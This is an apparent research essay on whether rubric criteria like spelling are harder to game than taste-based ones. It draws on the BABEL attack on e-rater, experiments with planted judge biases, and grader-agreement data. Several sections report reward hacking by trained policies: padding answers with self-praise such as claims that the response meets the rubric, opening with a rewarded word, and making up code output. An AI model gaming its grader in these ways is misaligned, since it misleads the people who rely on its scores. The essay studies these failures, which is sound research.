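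Perelman submitted BABEL essays to a practice site for the GRE, where e-rater graded them on a scale of 1 to 6. One essay asked, "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous to happenstance?" The feedback on such essays included the comment "articulates a clear and insightful position on the issue". To make longer essays, Perelman generated two from the same keywords and shuffled their paragraphs together at random. Sorting Perelman's 38 scores by length gives this result:

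| Length of essay | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 600 words | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 600 to 899 words | 7 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| 900 to 998 words | 26 | 0 | 11 | 15 |

The average is 5.3. The only BABEL essay that e-rater rejected ran to 1,071 words, which was over the limit.

Most of this is displacement. E-rater correctly counted the long, rare words and the many paragraphs, but the essays still meant nothing. Some of their credit for grammar, though, was probably exploitation. BABEL's essays contain phrases like "a affirmation", and Perelman cites research which found that the classroom version of e-rater caught only about 25 percent of preposition errors and 40 percent of article errors. A careful reader can settle by rule whether "a affirmation" is correct, but a program that claims to check grammar may still miss it.

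A defender of the common view can object that BABEL is mainly evidence against bad substitutes for criteria. "Develops its ideas" was never a checkable criterion, and measuring it by length doesn't make it one. That seems right, and it limits what the episode proves. But BABEL also spelled correctly, and its spelling earned points for a meaningless essay, which is a clear example of the critics' complaint about spelling as a criterion.

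### How the test makers answered BABEL

Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale for ETS, generating 106,239 BABEL essays for 100 prompts from five writing tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 and flagged none. A 2016 version, with new measures of coherence and grammar, lowered many scores to 3 on three tasks but barely changed them on the other two.

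Their explanation of the high scores applies to many other proxy rewards. E-rater adds up feature values without checking whether they are plausible. On its measure of rare vocabulary, the BABEL essays did not overlap with essays that students had written in good faith. The weights came from student essays, in which somewhat rarer words went with somewhat better writing. E-rater extended that relationship to essays with more rare words than any student uses. Strong optimization tends to push texts beyond the range in which anyone has checked that the proxy works.

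The same extremes make BABEL essays easy to detect. Cahill and colleagues trained a classifier on e-rater's own features, and it separated 21,851 BABEL essays from 19,409 genuine ones without an error. On 434,656 essays from real tests, it flagged fewer than a hundred, and human raters had marked nearly all of those as unscorable or given them the lowest score. ETS could send flagged essays to a person.

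Perelman replied that this solves a problem nobody has, since no student can run BABEL during an exam. The realistic threat is a student who has memorized some long words and learned to pad essays. It is uncertain how much that raises scores. In another ETS experiment, reviewed by Cahill and colleagues, replacing up to 5 percent of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms left 80 to 90 percent of the scores unchanged. Perelman considers 5 percent too little for a fair test and points to signs of gaming in real exams. E-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China 0.60 standard deviations higher than human raters did, and ETS researchers suggested that this might be partly because coaching schools have students memorize long passages.

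Some newer scoring engines resist the older tricks better. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a system built on language models that grades short written answers about how to handle a situation. Duplicating large passages lowered scores on average, and off-topic answers scored much lower. But the test used a fixed set of manipulations, and a policy in training would keep trying others until one worked.

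Language models have meanwhile made BABEL's achievement ordinary. Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, had ten models write 2,000 essays on two GRE prompts. Professional raters, who did not know that any of the essays came from AI, scored them, and so did e-rater. Here are three of the models:

| Model | Human average | E-rater average |
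|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 |
| Llama 1 (13B) | 1.82 | 4.04 |

E-rater scored all ten models' essays higher than human raters did, and it distinguished between the essays less well. Human raters gave about half of GPT-4's essays a 4 and about half a 5, while e-rater gave 98 percent of them a 5. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to nearly faultless language around shallow content. E-rater had agreed well with human raters on essays by people, where good language and good content usually go together. The comparison uses overall scores, so it doesn't isolate spelling or grammar. None of the models had trained on e-rater's scores, but they had learned to write clean prose, which e-rater's weights still treated as evidence of good content.

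Hao, who also worked on this study, denies that it shows e-rater to be flawed and says AI has changed the assumptions behind it. Hao's employer makes e-rater, but the distinction is fair, because a proxy can fail without any change to the program that measures it. Hao recommends that future scoring systems emphasize surface features less and evidence, reasoning and depth of analysis more, which would shift weight toward criteria that are harder to check.

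### When saturation is a success

The best reply to this argument is that the spelling in the LLM essays really is correct. Spelling was put on the rubric so that readers wouldn't have to read misspelled words, and in these essays they don't. A criterion that every draft meets may still serve its purpose as a minimum requirement, even if nobody notices it until a draft fails.

Reinforcement learning gives this reply some mathematical support. If one essay in a GRPO group of 16 fails the spelling criterion and the essays are otherwise equal, the failing essay gets an advantage of −3.9 and the other fifteen get +0.26 each. A saturated criterion therefore has no effect in most groups but can strongly penalize a rare failure. When the essays also differ on other criteria, the size of the penalty depends on how heavily spelling is weighted. If the developers removed the criterion because every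 draft already passed, nothing in the reward would stop misspellings from returning.

Saturation alone isn't reward hacking, because a flat spelling score doesn't make the essay worse. The score misleads only people who take 10 out of 10 as evidence of a capable writer, or who compare totals to decide who writes better. They will make the same error e-rater made with Llama 1.

But the reply holds only if the top score means that nothing important is missing and the generator reached it without making something else worse. Orthography in the Korean study only roughly meets the first condition, since a 500-word essay could contain four errors and still earn full marks. A stricter scale would delay saturation only briefly, because spelling can't get better than perfect. Coarse scales also don't fully explain saturation, since creative content was a yes-or-no criterion in the same rubric and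 only 10 of the 72 LLM ratings for it were positive. BABEL's essays failed the second condition, because they were spelled correctly but met no other demand a reader might have. Only training experiments can show whether a policy under optimization pressure makes a milder version of that trade-off, both for spelling and for presence criteria in general.

Saturation on some criteria also shifts optimization pressure to the others. The average LLM essay in the Korean study fell 28.21 points short of a perfect total. Orthography and register account for 0.14 of those points, while creative content, creative wording and natural phrasing account for 20.26, or 72 percent. A policy trained on that rubric could therefore gain the most on these last three criteria. Park and Han found little agreement on them, and according to the common view, that is where a generator would start learning its grader's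 preferences.

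## The case that the grader matters more than the kind of criterion

A program can check the criterion "the essay contains no commas" by searching for one character, but a language model checking it sometimes misses a comma. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compared twelve models' verdicts on such criteria with a program's. Each model got between 9 and 19 percent of its verdicts wrong. A policy trained on such verdicts can earn the point by avoiding commas or by writing in a way that makes the grader miss them.

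On the third view, a criterion fails when its grader is biased toward a feature that the policy can find and easily produce. The kind of criterion, such as whether it concerns punctuation or charm, matters much less.

### Quality, bias and noise

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* expresses this view as a simple model. A judge's score for draft *y* on prompt *x* is

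$$J(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+B(y)+\epsilon$$

Here *r*<sub>true</sub> is the quality that the rubric's author wanted. *B* is what the judge adds or takes away because of features such as length, flattery or a favourite phrase, and *ε* is noise. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the average bias while average quality stalls or falls:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[B]>0 \quad\text{while}\quad \frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{true}}]\le 0$$

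A bias that adds the same amount to every draft does no harm in GRPO, because it cancels out like the points from a saturated criterion. But if the judge adds 0.2 only to essays that end by thanking the reader, those essays score higher than equally good ones, and the next group will contain more of them. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) use a similar argument about constant bias in *Rubric Dropout* to tell hacking from ordinary leniency. A fixed bias shifts a judge's scores by a constant, so it cannot explain why the training judge's scores keep rising while a stronger judge's scores fall.

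Random grading errors are less dangerous than a bias of this kind. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty graders and concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, whereas wrongly given credit that a policy can learn to trigger can make training stall or collapse, even if it is rare at first. In one of the studies, a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40 percent of the mathematics questions still reached 72 percent accuracy, compared with 76 percent when all the rewards were right, but a different model collapsed with 30 percent reversed.

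### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody can observe *r*<sub>true</sub>, and a judge's biases are hard to separate from one another. CHERRL, the experimental setup that *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces, gets around this by planting a bias. One judge scores the draft on the rubric, and another looks for a single feature and awards a bonus if it finds it:

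$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,b$$

The value of *b* is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. The bonus *α* was 0.5 in the main experiments, half of the clean judge's 0-to-1 scale. Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges. The researchers used GRPO to train the policy, the much smaller Qwen3-4B, on the combined score and tracked its two parts separately.

They planted four biases, one at a time: toward particular words, a warm tone, self-praise, or a three-part format. They tested each on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for health questions. Hacking occurred in six of the eight settings, all except the warm tone on VerInstruct and the three-part format on HealthBench.

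The researchers dated the onset to the step where the gap between the biased and clean scores and the share of top-scoring drafts with the planted feature both met set thresholds. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often. The last column below gives the trained policy's score on a benchmark for the same kind of task (IFBench for instructions, HealthBench for health).

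| Task and planted bias | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health: warm tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Health: particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Instructions: particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions: three-part format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Health: self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| Instructions: self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |

Before training, Qwen3-4B scored 31.7 on instructions and 42.8 on health. Training on the clean judge alone raised these scores to 33.3 and 47.4. All six hacked policies scored 3.0 to 11.3 points below those trained on the clean judge alone. The three trained on instructions also ended below the untrained model, as did the self-praising policy on health. The other two health policies still improved a little over the untrained model, so a planted bias doesn't always cancel everything a policy learns from the rest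 of the score.

Some of the damage did not show up on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that also relies on an LLM judge. Three of the six hacked policies outscored the policy trained without a planted bias there. CHERRL's developers suspect that the habits their policies had learned also earned higher scores from Arena-Hard's judge.

The policies exploited warmth first, then particular words and format, and self-praise last. A program can search for words or count sections, while recognizing warmth or self-praise takes some judgment, so the order doesn't follow the line between checkable and taste criteria. This fits the third view, although these are features that a judge rewards rather than criteria on a rubric.

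### How a policy finds a bias

CHERRL's developers use the word discoverability for how soon a policy starts to exploit a bias. They expected it to depend on whether the favoured feature already accompanies good answers, because training on quality would then reinforce the feature as well. To test this, they computed an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun:

$$\text{OR}=\frac{P(F\mid T)\,/\,(1-P(F\mid T))}{P(F\mid \neg T)\,/\,(1-P(F\mid \neg T))}$$

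*F* means that a draft has the feature, and *T* means that it succeeds at the task, defined as a clean score above 0.5. Suppose that 1,000 drafts succeed and 1,000 fail, and that 56 of the successes and 100 of the failures contain self-praise. The odds of self-praise are then 56/944 among the successes and 100/900 among the failures. The odds ratio is therefore 0.53, which is the value for self-praise on instructions. A ratio of 1 would mean that self-praise is equally common in successful and failed drafts.

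Within each dataset, biases with lower odds ratios had later onsets. With three biases per dataset, a perfect ordering in both datasets would occur by chance 1 time in 36. But there were only six runs, and the ratio depends on the period over which it is measured. For the format bias on the instructions dataset, it is 0.86 over the first 60 steps and 1.01 over the first 30.

The odds ratio also seems too weak to explain such long delays. In the worked case, 36 percent of the self-praising drafts succeed, compared with 51 percent of the others. If a success is worth one point and a failure nothing, self-praise lowers the average score by 0.15 points but earns a bonus of 0.5, so it increases the total reward from the first step. A warm tone has no such penalty and should spread faster, but that hardly explains the difference between step 68 and step 460. How often the policy produces the feature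 at the start probably matters too. CHERRL's developers suggest rarity as the reason two settings never produced hacking.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured frequency directly, and used flaws that real judges already have. Their judges decided whether the answer to a mathematics problem matched a reference answer. Some of them accepted replies that contained no mathematics at all, such as a bare claim to be correct. For each type of empty reply, Lyu and colleagues computed its exposure, the number of rewarded examples to expect in one training step:

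$$\text{exposure}=N\,\hat{p}\,\text{FPR}$$

*N* is the number of drafts per step (256 in their runs), *p̂* is the share of drafts of that type, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is how often the judge accepts it. A type that makes up 4 percent of drafts and that the judge accepts 20 percent of the time has an exposure of 2.0. One that makes up 0.3 percent and that the judge accepts 90 percent of the time has an exposure of 0.7, so the policy should find the more common type first.

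The policy exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. The type of flaw it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6. However, the policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, almost never wrote empty replies on its own (19 times in 174,760 drafts), so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on data that included them. The result is therefore poor evidence about how often policies find a flaw unaided, though it is still good evidence about which flaw they find first.

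### How fast the habit spreads

Exploitability is how quickly a policy makes use of a bias after finding it. In the health run with planted words, the share of drafts with the favoured phrase rose from 20 to 60 percent in 18 steps. In the instruction run with a planted format, the share with the three-part structure took 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 percent.

CHERRL attributes the difference to how hard each feature is to write. The untrained Qwen3-4B was asked outright for each feature 300 times, and the biased judge checked the results. The model succeeded every time with particular words, 98.7 percent of the time with tone and 95 percent with self-praise, but only 66 percent with format. Enlarging the bonus by raising *α* from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset for words from step 133 to step 70, but format still took about 140 steps to spread from 20 to 30 percent of drafts. The explanation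 is plausible, though it rests on a single slow run.

It also implies that a bias can be safe with one policy and dangerous with another. A larger model would presumably produce the three-part format more reliably than Qwen3-4B did, which would make the same judge easier to exploit, but CHERRL tested no other policy.

### An exact criterion with a faulty checker

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a grader gets one checkable criterion wrong, which CHERRL doesn't show because it adds its bonus to the score of the whole draft. The policies solved arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can mark without error. The researchers then altered the program to also accept wrong answers that contained a certain word.

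Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy reached 85.6 percent with the exact checker, 64.3 percent when the rewarded word was "Certainly", and 0.6 percent when it was "python". With "Certainly", the policy learned to open with "Certainly!" and then usually did the sum correctly, but getting better at sums no longer increased its reward. With "python", it wrote Python code it couldn't run and made up the output.

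Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how common the pattern was at the start and to its conditional advantage, the average advantage that drafts with the pattern would have had under the exact checker. Rewarding a common pattern makes training collapse if the pattern goes with wrong answers, and level off too early if it goes with right ones. A rare pattern that goes with wrong answers tends to disappear before the policy can exploit it. This agrees with the CHERRL results on discoverability, and may explain why self-praise, which had the lowest odds ratios, did the most damage in CHERRL once the policy learned to exploit it.

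Another of their experiments shows that a grader's error rate can be a poor guide to how well it trains a policy. A checker that accepted any answer within a margin of the right one soon gave the point to nearly every draft, and learning stalled. In rubric terms, the checker's leniency had saturated the criterion even though the policy hadn't mastered it. Egashira and colleagues then had the checker accept near misses on only one side of the right answer. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start but trained worse policies, apparently because it pushed them to guess consistently too high or too low.

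These experiments show that a checkable criterion can fail because of its grader, but not that it is as likely to fail as a criterion based on taste, because the researchers chose the grader's errors.

### Biases that nobody planted

CHERRL has the same weakness, and even the smallest bonus tested was large, at 0.3 of a point on a scale of 0 to 1. A real judge's preference for self-praise may be weaker, but in *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that it can still be strong enough for a policy to learn to exploit. They trained policies on science questions with ordinary rubrics and an ordinary judge, Qwen3-32B. By step 600, one policy was filling its answers with claims about how good they were. One answer included the statement "The response meets the rubric criteria" and got a perfect score for a derivation that it described but didn't carry out. A search for such phrases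 flagged 75.2 percent of the policy's answers.

Wang and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with a few added sentences instructing it to give no credit for claims of correctness alone. The policy's average score dropped from 0.830 to 0.404, so about half of the original score was unearned. The bias therefore depended on the judge's instructions as well as on the model behind it.

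Their experiment also counts against a strong version of the third view. A second policy was trained with the same judge and rubrics, but only 1.7 percent of its answers were flagged, and the new instruction lowered its score only from 0.894 to 0.889. Before this training, the first policy had learned to imitate finished answers that a larger model wrote with the rubric in view. The second had written its own answers while the larger model, which could see the rubric, guided it word by word. Whether a judge's bias does any harm thus depends partly on what the policy already tends to write.

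The most direct test of this view is to change the judge while keeping the rubric fixed. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained one model on medical rubrics separately with each of five judges. The untrained model scored 0.257 on HealthBench, and the trained versions scored between 0.296 and 0.339, so the best judge produced about twice the improvement of the worst. Answer length also depended on the judge. On a sample of the questions, 4 percent of answers reached a limit of 4,000 characters before training, compared with 16 percent after training with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge and 97 percent with gpt-oss-120b.

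A judge that grades ordinary answers more accurately isn't necessarily harder to exploit. Lyu and colleagues compared a model with a version of it fine-tuned to check mathematics. The fine-tuned judge was right more often (97.9 percent against 93.3 percent), but it accepted one kind of empty reply on 63 percent of problems, compared with 13 percent for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. Greater general ability doesn't remove bias entirely either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a measure of how much meaningless padding swayed a judge fell from 0.547 for the weakest model to about 0.13 for the strongest ones.

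### Can a model stand in for true quality?

CHERRL uses a language model to judge quality. Two of the researchers checked the judge by grading answers from 24 randomly chosen training steps, and their scores differed from its scores by 0.095 on average, which is small next to a bonus of 0.5. But we can't tell from the average difference whether the judge's errors follow a pattern, and a policy can exploit only errors that do.

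Training on health questions with the clean judge, which had no planted bias, raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 but lowered the WritingBench score from 4.5 to 4.1. The judge may still have biases of its own. The rubrics may also have left out qualities that WritingBench measures. That would be displacement, a failure that the third view doesn't explain.

### How the kind of criterion comes back in

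The objection that most limits the third view is that a grader's biases may depend on what it grades. Pombal and colleagues provide evidence both for and against this. They examined self-preference, a model's tendency to overlook failures in its own output more often than in unrelated models' output. On criteria that a program can check, eleven of the twelve judges favored their own output, although the difference was statistically clear for only two. So even a strict rule doesn't guarantee an impartial grader. On HealthBench, however, self-preference was lower for criteria about following instructions, which tend to be verifiable, than for criteria about communication. Nobody trained a policy on these verdicts, but they suggest that the same judge can be more biased on some criteria than on others.

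LLM graders are also biased when they score conventions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research that found LLM essay graders penalize minor errors that human graders discount. A policy trained on such a grader might avoid anything that looks like a mistake, including the sentence fragments that a good writer uses for effect. This bias is easier to correct than a preference about voice, because a developer can list which errors count and check the grader's verdicts against that list.

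The criterion also matters because some criteria are harder to meet than others. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, policies exploited their judges only on hard problems. When few drafts earn a reward honestly, an undeserved reward stands out from the rest of the group, and its advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. The same should apply to a rubric criterion that drafts rarely meet. The language models' Korean essays always earned full marks for orthography but rarely earned credit for creative content. Training would therefore strongly reward a superficial attempt at creativity that fooled the grader, while a draft that hid a spelling mistake would gain almost nothing over drafts that spell correctly, as nearly all do.

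Finally, the equation that separates quality from bias assumes that a true quality exists. The criterion "the essay contains no commas" has one, and a program that searches for commas measures it without bias. Charm may not have one, because readers can disagree about which preferences count as quality and which count as bias. A developer can still remove a judge's bias toward self-praise or padding, which hardly any reader would defend, but the judge's remaining preferences will still reflect somebody's taste.

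## Do graders agree more on conventions than on ideas and style?

If the common view is right, graders should agree more on conventions than on ideas or voice. Schools and testing companies have plenty of data on grader agreement, but almost all of it comes from student essays that nobody optimized, so it can't show what happens to a criterion when a generator is trained on it.

### Two measures of agreement in Texas

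Texas students from grade 3 to grade 10 write an essay for a state test called STAAR. A program scores most of the essays, but two people also score a random sample, each giving 0 to 3 points for ideas and 0 to 2 for conventions. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* compares the two people's scores on 287,827 essays:

| Grade | Exact agreement, conventions | Exact agreement, ideas | QWK, conventions | QWK, ideas |
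|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69.2% | 67.8% | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 66.1% | 59.6% | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 73.5% | 68.7% | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 66.9% | 63.4% | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 65.8% | 64.0% | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 68.7% | 61.5% | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 9 | 73.5% | 68.1% | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 67.8% | 59.6% | 0.69 | 0.75 |

In every grade, graders gave the same score more often for conventions than for ideas, but quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) was higher for ideas. Whether conventions seem easier to grade consistently therefore depends on which measure is used.

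The Texas Education Agency also gives figures for 7,485 essays that it held back to test the scoring program. Agreement appears higher in this sample, but the agency calls the figures "falsely high" because the essays came from a set in which the two graders had mostly agreed. Exact agreement runs from 68.5 to 75.9 percent for conventions and from 61.4 to 70.1 percent for ideas, while QWK runs from 0.75 to 0.83 for conventions and from 0.78 to 0.88 for ideas. As in the other sample, exact agreement tends to be higher for conventions and QWK tends to be higher for ideas.

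The shorter scale for conventions can produce this pattern by itself. Suppose two graders score 100 essays from 0 to 3, and each grader gives every score to 25 essays. They match on 64 essays and differ by one point on the other 36, with 12 essays split between 0 and 1, 12 between 1 and 2, and 12 between 2 and 3. Exact agreement is 64 percent, and QWK is 1 − 36/250, or 0.86.

If the graders' judgments stay the same but every 3 is recorded as a 2, the twelve disagreements between 2 and 3 disappear, so exact agreement rises to 76 percent. But half of the scores are now 2, which lowers the disagreement expected by chance from 250 to 137.5, and QWK falls to 1 − 24/137.5, or 0.83.

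The Texas scores seem to follow this pattern. In grade 4, the average squared disagreement was about 0.56 for ideas and 0.42 for conventions, so graders were further apart on ideas in absolute terms. But scores for ideas also varied more from essay to essay, so chance would have produced a larger disagreement for ideas (about 2.06) than for conventions (about 1.28). QWK is higher for ideas because it measures disagreement relative to that baseline.

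A scoring rule also requires that an essay that gets 0 for ideas get 0 for conventions, however well the student spells. Two graders who both give 0 for ideas therefore have to agree on conventions. If one gives 0 for ideas and the other gives 1, they may have to disagree on conventions even if they noticed the same errors.

### Ten traits on one scale

Comparing traits is fairer when they are all scored on the same scale. In *ICLE++* (Li and Ng, 2024), trained undergraduates scored 1,006 persuasive essays by university students who were learning English. Two undergraduates scored each essay on ten traits, from 1 to 4 in half-point steps.

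| Trait | QWK | Same score | More than half a point apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion (linking words and phrases) | 0.723 | 57.5% | 6.6% |
| Organization | 0.714 | 57.3% | 8.9% |
| Vocabulary | 0.712 | 56.1% | 9.0% |
| Persuasiveness | 0.711 | 52.3% | 9.8% |
| Technical quality (grammar, spelling, punctuation) | 0.698 | 52.1% | 9.8% |
| Thesis clarity | 0.690 | 44.8% | 21.0% |
| Sentence structure | 0.689 | 58.3% | 6.8% |
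| Development of ideas | 0.674 | 56.6% | 9.0% |
| Prompt adherence | 0.674 | 49.4% | 19.2% |
| Coherence (flow of ideas) | 0.660 | 48.1% | 11.7% |

Technical quality, the closest of these traits to conventions, ranks fifth by QWK and seventh by exact agreement. Graders agreed about as well on how persuasive an essay was as on how correct it was. QWK varies by only 0.06 across the traits, so the ranking means little.

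Large disagreements among Li and Ng's graders were most common for thesis clarity and prompt adherence, mostly because the graders differed over what the criteria required rather than over taste. Some thought a thesis had to be stated explicitly, while others accepted one that was clear from the essay as a whole. One prompt made two statements, that the prison system is outdated and that society should not punish criminals, and graders disagreed about whether an essay had to address both. After discussion, they adopted a rule for each case, which the rubric could have included in a sentence or two.

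*iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) did find the order that the common view predicts, but in a very small sample. Two experienced writing tutors scored the same 24 short essays. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.80 for content, 0.82 for organization, 0.85 for vocabulary and 0.87 for language use, which covers grammar. With so few essays, the 95 percent confidence intervals for content (0.55 to 0.95) and language use (0.67 to 1.00) mostly overlap.

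### The halo effect

The National Writing Project, an American network that trains teachers, adapted the six traits into its own rubric, with each trait scored from 1 to 6. The rubric replaces voice with "stance", which covers formality, style and tone. Bang (2013) examined more than 9,000 student papers scored by two trained graders in *Reliability of National Writing Project's Analytic Writing Continuum Assessment System*. Agreement was between 89 and 93 percent for every trait, including conventions and stance.

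These figures are less impressive than they sound, because Bang, who worked for the Project, counted scores one point apart as agreement. Suppose graders give 35 percent of papers a 3, 35 percent a 4, 12.5 percent a 2, 12.5 percent a 5, 2.5 percent a 1, and 2.5 percent a 6. If they assigned scores at random in these proportions, 71 percent of the pairs would fall within a point of each other. With chance agreement that high, it would be difficult to show that one trait is harder to grade than another.

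Bang also ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations among many scores. In a set of 498 papers, one factor explained about 88 percent of the variance in all six traits. A paper with a high score for conventions nearly always had high scores for content and stance too.

One explanation is that the skills go together. The other is a halo effect, in which a grader's general impression of a text influences the scores for its separate qualities. For example, a grader who enjoys an argument may overlook missing commas. Correlations alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

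The choice of papers probably also strengthened the factor. The Project selected the 498 papers to cover every score from 1 to 6 about equally, so they included far more very strong and very weak papers than an ordinary class would produce. It also took only papers on which two graders were within a point of each other on at least six of seven scores.

Li and Ng found much weaker links between traits. Technical quality correlated at 0.66 with vocabulary, but only 0.44 with persuasiveness and 0.28 with prompt adherence. Their writers were learning English, and someone can argue well in a language they still write badly. Their graders also scored the ten traits before giving an overall score and settled disagreements by discussion, which may have helped them judge the traits separately.

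A halo effect matters here because it can make graders appear to agree about a trait when they actually agree about the essay as a whole. Suppose a share *w* of the variance in each trait's scores comes from the general impression and the rest from the trait itself, and that the two parts are independent. The correlation between two graders is then

$$\rho_{\text{observed}}=w\,\rho_{\text{general}}+(1-w)\,\rho_{\text{specific}}$$

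Suppose *w* is 0.88 and graders' general impressions correlate at 0.8. If their judgments of the trait itself correlate at 0.9 for conventions but only 0.2 for stance, the observed correlations are 0.81 for conventions and 0.73 for stance. Most studies would miss a difference that small, even though the difference in agreement about the trait itself is very large. Nearly equal agreement across traits, as in the National Writing Project's data, is therefore compatible with the common view but doesn't support it.

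The halo effect can also influence scores for conventions. In a 1979 experiment that Bang reviews, Freedman varied the content, organization, sentence structure and mechanics of essays, and twelve teachers gave each version an overall score. All four affected the scores, but content and organization had the most effect. If a grader's overall impression depends mainly on content and then affects the score for conventions, that score partly reflects content. Bang also cites an Educational Testing Service study, *Factors in the Judgment of Writing Quality* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961), as evidence that graders who give only an overall score attend to different aspects of the writing and are swayed by length and handwriting.

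### Style and voice

Few studies report how well graders agree on voice by itself. In the National Writing Project's data, graders agreed on stance about as well as on the other traits, but the method was very unlikely to reveal a difference. In the Korean essay ratings, by contrast, readers agreed very little on creative wording and natural phrasing, but those ratings cover only 30 essays.

*Toward Subtrait-Level Model Explainability in Automated Writing Evaluation* (Andrade-Lotero, Becker and colleagues, 2025) split two broad traits into eight narrow ones. Four specialists in English teaching shared the scoring of 225 middle-school texts, and each text received two scores. Agreement, measured by QWK, was highest for the conclusion (0.675) and the introduction (0.673). It was lower for keeping a formal style (0.464) and using vocabulary suited to the subject (0.384).

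This seems to support the common view, since even a hurried reader can see whether a text has a conclusion. Graders agreed especially well about texts that had no introduction or conclusion. But the graders couldn't see the assignment next to each student's text, and the texts answered 45 assignments in mixed order. Andrade-Lotero and colleagues suspect that this lowered agreement on style and vocabulary, because graders need to know the assignment to judge what is appropriate. The study had no trait for conventions, so its results can't be used to compare agreement on conventions with agreement on style.

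It does show that agreement can depend heavily on how broad a criterion is. Graders reached a QWK of only 0.338 on "purpose and organization" as a whole, but between 0.494 and 0.675 on each of its four parts. Two graders can notice the same good introduction and missing conclusion but weigh them differently in a single score. This pattern didn't appear for the other broad trait, "evidence and elaboration", whose QWK of 0.537 was in the middle of the range for its parts.

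Graders can learn the same traits and still disagree widely. Brimi (2011), in *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English*, gave the same student paper to 90 teachers who had spent at least two days learning the six traits and presentation. The 73 who graded on a 100-point scale gave it scores from 50 to 96. Some of this spread reflects different weights, because each teacher decided how many points every trait was worth, and some may reflect opinions of the paper's subject, abortion. Without separate scores for each trait, we can't tell how much of the spread came from voice. The National Writing Project's graders, by contrast, shared one rubric, practised on sample papers and had supervisors who corrected them during the scoring.

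### Where LLM judges differ from people

The results in Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, seem to contradict the common view that graders agree more on conventions. Five open-weight models scored essays without any training for the task. The best of them, Llama-3.1-70B, had a QWK with human scores on the ELLIPSE essays of 0.566 for cohesion but only 0.203 for grammar and 0.219 for conventions. ELLIPSE contains 6,482 essays by learners of English, scored from 1 to 5 in half-point steps.

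Most of the difference comes from harshness. Llama scored grammar and conventions about one point lower than people did, and it was consistent about it. Its average absolute error for grammar was 1.06 points, almost the same as the average amount by which it scored too low (1.04), so it can't have scored many essays too high. QWK penalizes a constant difference of this kind even if two graders rank the essays identically. The formula for QWK can also take this form:

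$$\text{QWK}=\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(J,H)}{\mathrm{Var}(J)+\mathrm{Var}(H)+(\bar{J}-\bar{H})^2}$$

*J* stands for the judge's scores, *H* for the human scores, and the last term in the denominator is the squared difference between their averages. Removing that term gives roughly the QWK we would get by adding a fixed amount to each of the judge's scores to correct its harshness. The last column below applies this to the averages Kucia and colleagues published. The table includes DREsS, another collection of essays by learners of English, with three traits.

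| Essays | Trait | QWK | Llama's average error | QWK after correction (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE | Cohesion | 0.566 | −0.12 | 0.58 |
| ELLIPSE | Syntax | 0.414 | −0.48 | 0.54 |
| ELLIPSE | Vocabulary | 0.278 | −0.55 | 0.43 |
| ELLIPSE | Phraseology | 0.247 | −0.74 | 0.45 |
| ELLIPSE | Conventions | 0.219 | −1.05 | 0.52 |
| ELLIPSE | Grammar | 0.203 | −1.04 | 0.49 |
| DREsS | Language | 0.458 | −0.50 | 0.56 |
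| DREsS | Organization | 0.393 | −0.24 | 0.41 |
| DREsS | Content | 0.391 | +0.18 | 0.40 |

After the correction, conventions trail cohesion by about 0.06 instead of 0.35, and both conventions and grammar move ahead of vocabulary and phraseology. On DREsS, the most language-based trait was already ahead, and the correction widens its lead. Llama therefore ranked essays by correctness much better than its raw QWK indicates. GRPO training depends on the ranking, because a constant penalty cancels out.

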